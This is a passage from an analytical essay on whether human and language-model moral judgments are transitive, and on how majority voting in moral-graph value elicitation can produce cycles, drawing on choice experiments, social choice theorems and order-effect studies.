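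Passing the weak utility test or the mixture test also doesn't prove that a judge has a view. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer passes both, because all her probabilities are one half. The first judge's figures of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 would also fit someone who gives a full cycle of answers one day in five and tosses a coin on the other four. A researcher could tell these people apart only by looking at which combinations of answers each gave on the same day. The high certainty test rules out both the coin-tosser and the person who sometimes cycles, but it also rules out anyone who is honestly unsure.

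### Tests on people

The best-known evidence that people's choices can form cycles comes from a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles in which a bigger prize came with slightly worse odds. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $22.40. Tversky expected some people to ignore a small difference in the odds and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better odds when the difference was large. This pattern has the same structure as the spectrum argument, with prizes and odds in place of the duration and intensity of pain.

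Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to circular choices. Each chose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other choices mixed in so that they wouldn't repeat answers from memory. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it most of the time, and found loops in these majority preferences.

According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable test and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

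They then checked the same eight people against the mixture model. Six had choice frequencies that broke the inequality somewhere, but for five of them the departure was small enough to be due to chance. One of those five broke six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles, but all so narrowly that an orderly chooser would do as badly about a third of the time. The one clear failure came from a group that Tversky had picked because its members were likely to fail.

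Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They added a second set of gambles, all worth the same on average, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student made 818 choices, including practice and distractor rounds. One student failed the mixture test on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody failed on the third set. Those were the only two failures in 54 tests, and chance alone would produce two or three. The two failing sets of answers contained 29 and 46 loops, but twelve of the passing sets contained more than 29, so a researcher who only counted loops would have identified the wrong students.

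Nearly everybody passes this test, which could just mean that the test is weak. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers whose probabilities broke the mixture model, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. That is reasonably good, but the choosers were picked at random from everything outside the model. Someone whose preferences are circular only one day in five, like the person described above, fits the model, so the test wouldn't detect her cycles however many times it was repeated.

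Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. Many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicted. This is compatible with the findings of Regenwetter and colleagues, because someone can pass the mixture test while their majority choices form a loop. The arrows in a moral graph come from majorities, so loops in majority choices are the more worrying violation there.

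Preferences can be unsteady without being circular, though. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the mixture test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, using 15 choices for each pair of items. It found that their preferences varied but stayed transitive.

Choosing between gambles is very different from judging values. The closest human study is *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025), in which 28 participants compared short descriptions of people violating different moral principles. All 28 passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test. The high certainty model fitted badly, and the model in which people draw on several rankings did best in a statistical comparison.

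So these people seem to have had orderly moral views that they were rather unsure of. That's encouraging for anyone who wants to build chains, but asking about each pair once still isn't enough. If a judge's answers come from several rankings, asking once will sometimes combine answers from different rankings.

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* also tested moral judgments against the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, using 21 versions of a war dilemma. The judgments were rational and coherent, as the title says. But the possible solutions to that dilemma differ in how many people die, so participants had numbers to compare, which a judge comparing Tact with Comfort does not have.

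### Language models and moral violations

Wasson and colleagues gave five language models a task like the one given to the 28 people. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that people everywhere weigh a few distinct moral concerns. The principles were authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each question gave the model two one-sentence descriptions of somebody violating one of the principles, and the model chose which was morally worse. In one description, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are.

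Seven principles make 21 pairs. The team wrote all 21 pairs at each of six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 answers for each model and 60 altogether.

They didn't need to repeat any question. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The models had to reply with "1" or "2", so the team read off the probabilities of those two replies. The same prompt always gives the same probabilities, so a loop in this experiment can't be the kind of slip a tired person makes.

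The number of sets that passed each test, out of 12 for each model, was as follows:

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues fairly describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far from random. Only 5,040 of the more than two million ways to answer 21 questions of this kind, or 0.24%, fit a ranking, so a model that answered at random would almost never pass the weak utility test. These models passed it 60% of the time. Most of the failures were slight. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 groups of three principles formed a loop, and changing a single answer would have removed it. No set had more than five loops.

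The low scores on the high certainty test don't mean that the models' judgments formed cycles either, because a set fails that test if even one of its 21 answers has a probability between one tenth and nine tenths. DeepSeek had a usable ranking in nine sets, but none of those nine passed the test.

The mixture results are harder to explain away. All 13 sets that passed the mixture test also passed the weak utility test, but 23 other sets passed only the weak utility test, which means they fitted a single ranking but no mixture of rankings. The judge who was certain of both steps and undecided about the direct move also passed the weak utility test and failed the mixture test. In those 23 sets, the model's answers were consistent in direction but not in strength, and strength matters when an algorithm passes support along a chain.

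A few loops look fairly solid. At the second level of severity, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a loop among the same three violations: a staff member talking over the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a retired general announcing that he would never buy an American product. Both models had this loop whichever description in a pair came first, so it can't be due to order. But it needn't reflect a firm circular view, because the test counts a loop even if one of its three answers is only just above one half.

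### When the pair is reversed

Swapping the order of the two descriptions often changed which one a model judged worse, though it shouldn't have. Testing five models at six levels of severity gave 30 comparisons between a set and its reversed version. The swap changed the ranking or the loops in 26 of the 30. It changed whether the model passed the weak utility test in eight, and whether it passed the mixture test in five. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders at three of its six levels, DeepSeek at one, and the other three models at none.

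A ranking of seven principles depends on 21 answers and changes if any one of them does, so the figure of 26 out of 30 is less bad than it sounds. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) gave 20 older models 1,730 moral dilemmas and checked how often each made the same choice when the options changed places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 96.1% of the time. If each of 21 answers independently had that chance of staying the same after a swap, all 21 would stay the same only about 43% of the time. A model whose answers stayed the same 91% of the time would change at least one answer in about 26 sets out of 30.

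Some of the changes were much bigger. At the fourth level of severity, Grok ranked a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven violators. After the swap, it ranked her second from last, and most of the ranking reversed. Gemini's rankings at the fourth and fifth levels also nearly reversed. Violations of physical care never came last in the original order, but they did in four of the rankings after the swap.

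A bias towards one position can make a judge look more transitive. Suppose researchers keep the violations in a fixed list and always present the one higher on the list first. A judge who always picks the first description, without reading either, will produce a perfectly transitive ranking that matches the list. If the researchers swap every pair, the judge will produce the list in reverse. So when Grok or Gemini passes the weak utility test in both orders with nearly opposite rankings, it would be a mistake to count this as two successes.

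A researcher who runs both orders can at least discover this, so the single-judge test needs both versions of every pair. How presentation order affects people, and how earlier questions affect later ones, is a larger subject.

### What pooling hides

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before they look for a ranking. To see the effect of this, Wasson and colleagues took each pair of principles and averaged the model's 12 probabilities (six levels of severity, each in two orders). Four of the five models then passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test, while Llama still failed. The four models' rankings were almost identical, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, as in most of the 28 people's rankings.

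Gemini is the clearest case. It failed the mixture test on all 12 of its separate sets, but its average passed.

This is suspect because pooling two sets of answers can make them pass the mixture test even when each set fails it separately. If both sets fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture.

With the weak utility test, pooling can do either. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which $(P_{xy}, P_{yz}, P_{xz})$ is $(0.9, 0.6, 0.9)$ on one occasion and $(0.2, 0.9, 0)$ on another. The first fits the ranking $x$, $y$, $z$ and the second fits $y$, $z$, $x$. Their average is $(0.55, 0.75, 0.45)$, which is a cycle because $x$ is preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Averaging answers from different people can produce cycles in the same way.

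Wasson and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from those models' separate sets. Their own results show GPT-5.2 giving exactly its pooled ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five models, so its pooled ranking may well reflect a real preference, whereas Gemini's matches none of the rankings it gave in the separate sets.

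This also weakens the human result somewhat. Researchers can't observe a person's probabilities directly, so they estimate them from repeated choices, and Wasson and colleagues cite *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* as an example of pooling in research on people. If the 28 participants answered about different violations of the same principle and the researchers combined the answers, the averaging could have produced some of their orderliness on the mixture test. The test is therefore easier to pass than it looks, but the result still has some value, because Llama failed even after pooling.

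The shared ranking may also reflect how bad the particular acts are. Earlier human raters had judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation at every level of severity, so a model that puts killing cats above a tactless joke may not be ranking care above loyalty as principles. This doesn't affect the tests for loops, which only require the same seven descriptions throughout a set.

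### Position bias and reasoning

Language models also compare things unrelated to morality, and companies use them to grade other models' output. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are now several generations old. Each judge read an instruction and replies from two chatbots, then decided which reply followed the instruction better.

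GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for about 4% of instructions when the three chatbots were far apart in quality, and for 8.45% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 21% to 23% of instructions, however far apart the chatbots were. This is a problem for value upgrades because a good chain consists of small steps between similar values, and the better judge's verdicts were non-transitive more often when the options were similar.

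However, most of these failures involved ties and weren't cycles. Xu and colleagues treated a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted a set of judgments as non-transitive if, say, A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. A judge who considers some options on a par could reasonably answer like that. Without the rule about ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rate for the closest chatbots fell from 8.45% to 2.86%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate fell to 2% or less.

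Transitive verdicts don't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo was a good judge. The position of the replies affected its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that, once they had averaged out the effect of position, other fixed biases decided the verdicts, such as a preference for longer replies. A judge that ranked everything by length would be perfectly transitive, whether it was ranking replies or values cards.

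Much of the better judge's non-transitivity came from the order in which it saw the answers. Xu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, which cut GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. They also separated out the instructions on which all three of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. For the closest chatbots, only 1 of these 217 instructions produced non-transitive verdicts, compared with 67 of the nearly 600 others.

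Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause of cycles, and that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes shifts criteria when comparing similar replies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They may be right, but one case in 217 is weak evidence. More usefully, their figures suggest that a judge whose verdicts stay the same when the replies are swapped hardly ever produces cycles, at least on this task.

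Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning before judging, again with the closest chatbots. The number of instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap rose from 217 to 301, but the number of non-transitive results more than doubled, from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead, without asking for its reasoning, reduced non-transitive results only slightly, from 68 to 64.

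Part of this increase may come from the method. A model that has just argued for one reply tends to be nearly certain of it, so if it argues for the other reply after the swap, the average is close to one half and counts as a tie. But ties can't explain the whole increase, since the number also doubled, from 23 to 47, when Xu and colleagues dropped the tie rule.

Asking an older model to write out its reasoning is different from using a newer one trained to reason at length. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five of their models because they couldn't extract the probabilities they needed after a model had deliberated. They left out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide those probabilities. Other researchers have found that models may reach a different conclusion when they can elaborate before answering, and Wasson and colleagues call it an open question whether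 deliberation would make moral choices more transitive. Someone could test this by asking a reasoning model the same question many times and counting the answers, as psychologists do with people.

These tasks also differ from the one in a moral graph. Someone who decides which of two acts is worse can apply the same standard to every pair, but in Moral Graph Elicitation each pair comes with its own story about what the first value was really about. None of these experiments gave the judge a new reason with each pair, so people or models that passed them might still make judgments that form cycles when they compare value upgrades.

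## Cycles produced by combining many raters

A moral graph could contain cycles even if every rater judged consistently. Its arrows record what majorities think, and majority verdicts can form a cycle that no individual rater accepts. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in a 1785 essay on majority decisions.

Three raters are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose Priya, Sam and Lena are deciding how to answer a friend who has written a bad novel. Priya thinks the friend needs support above all, so she ranks Comfort first, then Tact, then Candour. Sam thinks the friend must be told the truth but that the wording matters, so he ranks Tact first, then Candour, then Comfort. Lena wants either a straight answer or plain kindness and thinks Tact does both badly, so she ranks Candour first, then Comfort, then Tact.

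| Move | Priya | Sam | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour to Tact | yes | yes | no |
| Tact to Comfort | yes | no | yes |
| Comfort to Candour | no | yes | yes |

The three raters approve each move by two votes to one, so the moves form a cycle from Candour to Tact to Comfort and back to Candour. Yet each rater has an ordinary ranking and rejects one of the moves.

Sam votes for the move from Candour to Tact. Because the majority also accepts the move from Tact to Comfort, the ranking algorithm passes some of his support on to Comfort, the value he considers least wise. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* proposes an adjustable limit on how far support can travel up the graph. A limit of one step would keep Sam's support from reaching Comfort, but it would also remove most of what chaining was meant to add.

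Adding more raters doesn't prevent cycles. If three raters each rank three values at random, their majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18, or 5.6%. As the number of raters grows, the probability rises to about 8.8%.

Loops caused by mistakes, by contrast, practically disappear with enough votes. If everybody shares the same ranking but independently gets each comparison wrong 30% of the time, one person's answers to the three pairs form a loop 21% of the time. When 15 people vote on each pair, the majority is wrong only 5% of the time, and the chance of a loop falls below 5%.

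A larger sample will remove most of the cycles if raters disagree because some of them have misjudged which value is wiser. It won't if they disagree because they care about different things, as Priya, Sam and Lena do.

### How far majority votes can lead

David McGarvey proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) that consistent raters can produce any pattern of majority arrows. His proof builds the pattern by adding two raters for each arrow. For an arrow from Candour to Tact, the first rater ranks Tact, then Candour, then all the other values in some order. The second ranks all the other values in the reverse order, then Tact, then Candour. The two raters agree that Tact is wiser than Candour and cancel each other out on every other pair.

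The graph from the American trial has 100 arrows, so 200 people with consistent rankings of all 85 values could have produced it. Another 200 people, also with consistent rankings, could have produced the same graph with any of its arrows reversed. The shape of a majority graph therefore doesn't show whether the people behind it were consistent.

However, McGarvey's recipe gives every arrow a majority of only 101 to 99. Large enough majorities rule out short cycles. A person with a consistent ranking can accept at most two of the three moves in a loop of three, so average support for those moves can't exceed two thirds. For a loop of $k$ values, the limit is $(k-1)/k$. If more than two thirds of the same group of people supported each arrow, loops of three would be impossible. Loops of ten would still be possible unless support rose above 90%.

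In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976), Richard McKelvey studied where a series of majority votes can end up. In his model, each option is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers the option closer to their ideal point.

To apply this to the friend's novel, let the first coordinate measure how blunt to be (negative numbers are gentle) and the second how much detail to go into (negative numbers are brief). Put Priya's ideal at (0, 0), Sam's at (40, 0) and Lena's at (0, 40). The table follows four moves and gives the distance of each value from each rater's ideal:

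| Value | Position | Priya | Sam | Lena | Who accepts the move to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| First move | (29, 29) | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Sam and Lena |
| Second move | (29, −28) | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Priya and Sam |
| Third move | (67, 11) | 67.9 | 29.2 | 73.0 | Sam and Lena |
| Fourth move | (−66, 11) | 66.9 | 106.6 | 72.1 | Priya and Lena |

A majority of the three raters accepts every move, but the last value is much further from each rater's ideal than the first. It amounts to extreme gentleness, which none of them wanted. All three would gladly return to the first value, which would complete a cycle.

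McKelvey proved that such cycles are normal. Unless the voters' ideals happen to balance around a central point, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. This is a serious problem for a method that relies on majority votes to lead towards wisdom.

The example is a little unrealistic because its moves are so large. The fourth goes from very blunt to very gentle and brings its two supporters only about one unit closer to their ideals. GPT-4 wrote stories only about pairs of values that it had grouped as similar, so raters in the trial would rarely have faced a move that large. Smaller cycles among similar values could still occur.

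McKelvey's model also assumes that raters judge a value by its distance from their own ideal, which is debatable for judgments of wisdom. Under the 2024 paper's definition, a rater should ask whether the new value makes the old one unnecessary, and can answer yes even for a value they wouldn't have chosen themselves. If raters reliably did this, McKelvey's model wouldn't describe them. But a rater who reads a short story and says whether its narrator became wiser may well be asking whether the narrator became more like the rater.

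### Different people behind each arrow

Condorcet, McGarvey and McKelvey all assume that everyone votes on every pair. But each participant in the American trial judged only three stories, which makes cycles easier to produce.

Suppose Priya, Sam and Lena each see only two of the three stories, and don't see the one they would have rejected. Priya and Sam judge the move from Candour to Tact, Priya and Lena the move from Tact to Comfort, and Sam and Lena the move from Comfort to Candour. Every move now wins unanimously. The two-thirds limit no longer applies, because it depended on the same people voting on all three pairs.

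Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants "overwhelmingly converge" on the direction of the moves, but different groups of people judged different pairs. Agreement that strong would make short cycles unlikely if the same people had judged every pair. The software picked stories close to each participant's own value, so a story about religious guidance went mostly to people with related concerns, and a story about critical thinking probably went to others. GPT-4 also wrote new stories throughout the trial, so people who took part early couldn't judge pairs that involved later values.

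A participant could test a group of three values only if their three stories covered all three pairs in the group. If the software had drawn each person's stories at random from 100, the chance that at least one of the 500 participants would get a particular set of three would have been about 0.3%. The software instead chose stories by similarity, which improves those odds because neighbouring values tend to appear together, but the trial wasn't designed to produce complete sets.

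The formal definition of a moral graph includes which user cast each vote, so researchers could check whether anyone voted for more than one arrow in a cycle. If nobody did, the cycle would not be evidence that any individual's judgments are circular.

### More information about values

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest a general answer to problems of this kind. Several results in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's views into one decision, show that no method based on rankings alone can satisfy a short list of reasonable demands. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that social choice requires "broadening its informational base". A moral graph does this by including what people attend to, which contexts their values suit and how they think the values fit together. The researchers think this may get around the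 impossibility results, though they leave the full argument for another time.

Extra information helps only if the method uses it, and the step that creates an arrow uses very little. Priya may have an excellent reason for preferring Comfort, and GPT-4 may have included that reason in the story, but only her yes counts in the end. The same answers from the three raters would produce the same cycle whatever their reasons were.

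The contexts do more. As with a single judge, labelling each vote with its own occasion could split the cycle into separate verdicts.

The method can also add new values. When two values conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues look for a third that people on both sides consider wiser. It might show how to do both things at once, or get closer to what matters than either does. Voters in an ordinary election can't usually resolve a deadlock by inventing a better candidate. Suppose someone suggests Respect, which means paying attention to what the friend is really asking for and using that to decide how much truth and how much comfort to give. If Priya, Sam and Lena all accept Respect as wiser than their favourites, the loop among the other three values hardly matters.

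*OpenAI x DFT* describes many such cases, in which a Republican and a Democrat had each chosen a different value and both voted that a third was wiser. But a majority might later prefer another value to Respect, and then another to that one. In McKelvey's model, some other option almost always beats the current one. So the reply works if people who care about different things can recognise the same value as an improvement and still prefer it when new ones appear. The trial is good evidence that they can do the first, at least for some values, but it didn't test the second.

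### Cycles as a sign of conflict

The researchers' other reply is to treat the remaining cycles as a sign of disputes that need a different procedure. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* distinguishes questions with a wise answer that everyone could accept from questions about which group wins and which loses. On the second kind, participants would claim that their own group's value is the more comprehensive one instead of asking what is wise. The institute hoped that such manipulation would show up as cycles, which it otherwise expected to be rare. It recommended "aggressively" undoing the arrows involved, erasing the related votes and leaving the dispute to some other procedure.

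Klingefjord and colleagues keep this interpretation in the 2024 paper. They say they have no answer to such cycles, and suggest either dividing the public among separate personalised models or settling the question another way, such as by voting.

Some conflicts over who gets what produce cycles. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote and start with $60, $40 and $0. The second and third people would prefer $0, $60 and $40. The first and third would then prefer $40, $0 and $60, after which the first and second would prefer the original split. Every possible division can be outvoted in this way, because some pair can always gain by taking money from the third person.

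The simplest kind of conflict, between two groups, produces no majority cycle. If 60% of raters prefer one value and 40% prefer the other, the majority draws an arrow towards the first and the graph looks orderly. Adding more values doesn't create a cycle either if the members of each group all share one ranking, because the larger group decides every pair. The institute's early design treated each vote as an arrow, so two opposed groups would have made a loop between two values. The majority rule in the 2024 paper removes the smaller group's arrows.

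This is a serious gap, because the institute specifically wanted to stop majorities from misusing the process against minorities. The stricter rule in *OpenAI x DFT* against pairs with a substantial opposing minority would catch a 60–40 split like this one from the votes on that single pair, without relying on cycles.

Cycles can also appear without a conflict of interest. Priya, Sam and Lena all want what is best for their friend, and none of them gains if a particular value wins. Discarding their votes on the assumption that they were competing for power would ignore an honest disagreement. Asking each of them to vote for a favourite wouldn't help either, because they all have different favourites and the result would be a three-way tie.

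A rule that deletes cycles could encourage the manipulation it is meant to detect. A group that can't win the vote on one arrow might be able to swing the votes on two others to complete a cycle, and the rule would then delete all three arrows.

### Whether deliberation reduces cycles

Some political scientists are more hopeful about majority voting because they think discussion changes how people disagree. Candour, Tact and Comfort can be placed on a line from the most truth to the most reassurance. A person's ranking is single-peaked on this line if they rank values lower the further they lie from their favourite on either side. With three values, this means never ranking the middle one last. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings on the same line, their majorities can't form a cycle. Priya's and Sam's rankings fit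 the line, but Lena's doesn't, because she ranks Tact last.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues tested whether deliberation brings people closer to sharing such a line. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public reads balanced briefings, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after the event. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on the same line.

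That share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among participants who seemed to have deliberated well. Participants seem to have come closer to agreeing on what their disagreement was about, which is a more realistic aim than consensus on a question like abortion. They didn't generally come to agree on the best option, so the increase wasn't a by-product of consensus.

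The measure is only indirectly about cycles, though. With three options, the share can never be below two thirds, because at least one of the options must be last for no more than a third of the voters. Priya, Sam and Lena are at that minimum. Now suppose that there are 100 raters, of whom 49 share Priya's ranking, 49 share Sam's and 2 share Lena's. The share has risen to 98%, but the cycle survives:

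- Tact beats Candour by 98 to 2.
- Comfort beats Tact by 51 to 49.
- Candour beats Comfort by 51 to 49.

This cycle disappears if one person moves from Sam's ranking to Priya's, because the vote between Candour and Comfort is then tied. A shared line therefore makes cycles unlikely, but rules them out only if everyone is on it.

Klingefjord and colleagues say that their transition stories borrow from deliberative democracy, because participants see the moral reasoning behind a move before they vote on it. In a survey afterwards, 70.3% agreed that they learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they gained respect for the other participants. Neither figure measures whether anyone's ranking changed.

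The comparison with Deliberative Polls is also generous. Participants talked to a chatbot rather than to one another, and half of them finished the whole process within 15 minutes. The researchers chose their three questions to be divisive, whereas List and his colleagues found larger effects on less prominent issues.

GPT-4's account of what two values are "really about" changes from one pair to the next, so it doesn't give raters a common line on which to compare the values.

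### The single cycle in the trial

The trial's 100 arrows contain one small cycle, which is reassuring only if random arrows would typically contain more.

The 2024 paper gives no baseline for how many cycles to expect by chance, but a rough one is easy to work out. A cycle of three values needs an arrow between every pair of them. The 85 values form 98,770 groups of three, but the arrows cover only 2.8% of the possible pairs. If the arrows were placed at random, only about two groups would have all three arrows. If their directions were also random, each of those groups would have a one in four chance of forming a cycle. The expected number of three-value cycles is therefore about 0.5, and a similar calculation gives slightly under 0.5 for four-value cycles.

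Including longer cycles brings the average to between three and four per graph, though a minority of graphs with many cycles account for much of that. If "small" means three or four values, roughly three in four random graphs would have at most one small cycle. The trial's result is therefore about what coin flips would produce, mainly because the graph is too sparse to contain many cycles.

This baseline is too simple because the arrows weren't distributed at random. GPT-4 grouped similar values, which concentrates the arrows in fewer pairs and completes more sets of three. Separating the arrows by context has the opposite effect, because a real cycle needs all its arrows to hold in the same context. The paper shows winning values for six contexts, two for each question. The group sizes in the table below are invented, and the last column assumes that each arrow belongs to one of six contexts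 at random.

| Where the 100 arrows fall | Expected cycles of three, ignoring contexts | Expected cycles of three within one context |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere among the 85 values | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Within 5 groups of 17 values | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| Within 17 groups of 5 values | 8.5 | 0.24 |

Depending on the row and column, one cycle is either far fewer or far more than chance would produce. The true figure probably lies between the two columns, because similar values tend to come up in similar contexts. Narrowing it down would require knowing the actual groups, the context of every arrow, and whether the researchers looked for cycles within contexts or across all of them.

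The coin flips also pose a problem, because a rater who answers "no" to the story that leads from discipline to curiosity hasn't said that discipline is wiser than curiosity. They may see a shift in focus or find the story unconvincing. Under the rules in the 2024 paper, a majority of such votes leaves the pair without an arrow rather than reversing it. An arrow's direction therefore comes from GPT-4, which selected the value that the person in the story starts from.

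If GPT-4 had its own ranking of the values and wrote stories only from lower values to higher ones, the graph could never contain a cycle, however people voted. Raters who tossed a coin for every answer would remove about half of the arrows, but the rest would still all point from lower to higher values in GPT-4's ranking. From a low number of cycles, we could conclude only that GPT-4 was consistent, and nothing about the raters.

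The trial produced a cycle, so GPT-4 can't have followed a single ranking every time it proposed a move. It must have proposed at least one set of moves that leads back to its start, and a majority of raters must have accepted each of them. But GPT-4 could still have followed a ranking most of the time, which would make the true baseline lower than any calculation based on coin flips.

The 2024 paper doesn't say whether GPT-4 ever wrote stories in both directions for the same pair. *OpenAI x DFT* describes the 2 arrows that the institute dropped as "bidirectional". These could have come from reversed stories or from votes for "a decrease" in wisdom, which *OpenAI x DFT* allows. If they came from votes for a decrease, raters could object to GPT-4's direction and seldom did, which would count in the method's favour. The institute released its data and code, so counting the pairs that have a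 story in each direction would settle the question.

If reversed stories exist, the small cycle might involve only two values, because raters who find both stories convincing could give each a majority. That would suggest that the stories themselves persuaded the raters, which is very different from finding that the raters disagree, as Priya, Sam and Lena do.

The cycle proves that no single ranking of the 85 values fits every arrow, at least if the arrows in the cycle share a context. The absence of other cycles proves much less. If nobody had judged the move from Comfort to Candour, the arrows from Priya, Sam and Lena would form a chain from Candour to Tact to Comfort. The graph would then count as free of cycles, even though Sam's vote would still go to the value he ranks last.

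## How presentation order changes the judgment

By the time a rater in the American trial judged a transition story, she had described her own value to a chatbot, and she might have judged one or two other stories as well. None of this bears on which value is wiser, but all of it could affect her answer. For the move from Candour to Tact, an experimenter could vary three things separately:

- the position of the values, by putting the card for Tact above or below the card for Candour
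- the earlier questions, by asking about Comfort before this pair or after it
- the direction of the story, by having the narrator give up Candour for Tact or Tact for Candour

The trial wasn't designed to separate these influences, so the evidence about their effects has to come from other experiments.

### Which option comes first

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, measured how presentation order affects language models' moral choices. They gave 85 models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. Their consistency score is the share of dilemmas in which a model saves the same people after the two groups swap places. The score is 0 for a model that always saves the group listed first and 1 for a model that ignores order.

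In one dilemma, a model had to choose between two criminals and two women. Its written reasoning was that the numbers were equal, that the choice was essentially random, and that it would "select the first group as presented". This is a tolerable way to break a tie, but in a moral graph it would add an arrow between two values that are on a par and should have none, and the order of presentation would determine the arrow's direction. Some of the reversals that Wasson and colleagues found when they swapped moral violations may have come from ties like this.

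The consistency score doesn't distinguish the effect of position from chance. Samway and colleagues let most of their models answer with some randomness, so a model's answer could change after a swap even if the order had no effect on it. A model that always chose at random would score about 0.5, and so would a model that chose the same option in both orders on half of the dilemmas and followed position on the rest. Asking each question twice in the same order would distinguish these two models.

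Samway and colleagues also varied whether a model gave its reasons before or after its decision. On a measure of how often the models saved the larger group, they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. The dilemmas were the same, so the order caused the difference. A transition story also gives a judge reasons before she decides, but those reasons are written by GPT-4 rather than by the judge herself.

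### What the judge answered earlier

Most research on how earlier questions affect later judgments uses variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing the death of one. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed pairs of moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order affected the judgments of all three groups by a similar amount.

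They included philosophers because of the expertise defence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes this as the argument that experiments on laypeople can't show that trained philosophers have the same weakness. The 2012 result counted against the defence, and the two researchers then tested it under conditions more favourable to it in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015).

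This time they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two scenarios on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The average ratings were:

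| Scenario | When shown first | When shown second | Size of the effect (Cohen's $d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Participants rated Switch a full point worse when it followed one of the other scenarios, while their ratings of Push hardly changed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman explain that ratings of Switch shift easily and tend to match the ratings that came before. Presumably, someone who has just condemned pushing a hiker finds it awkward to approve of another way of killing one person to save five, but someone who has just approved of Switch can still condemn Push.

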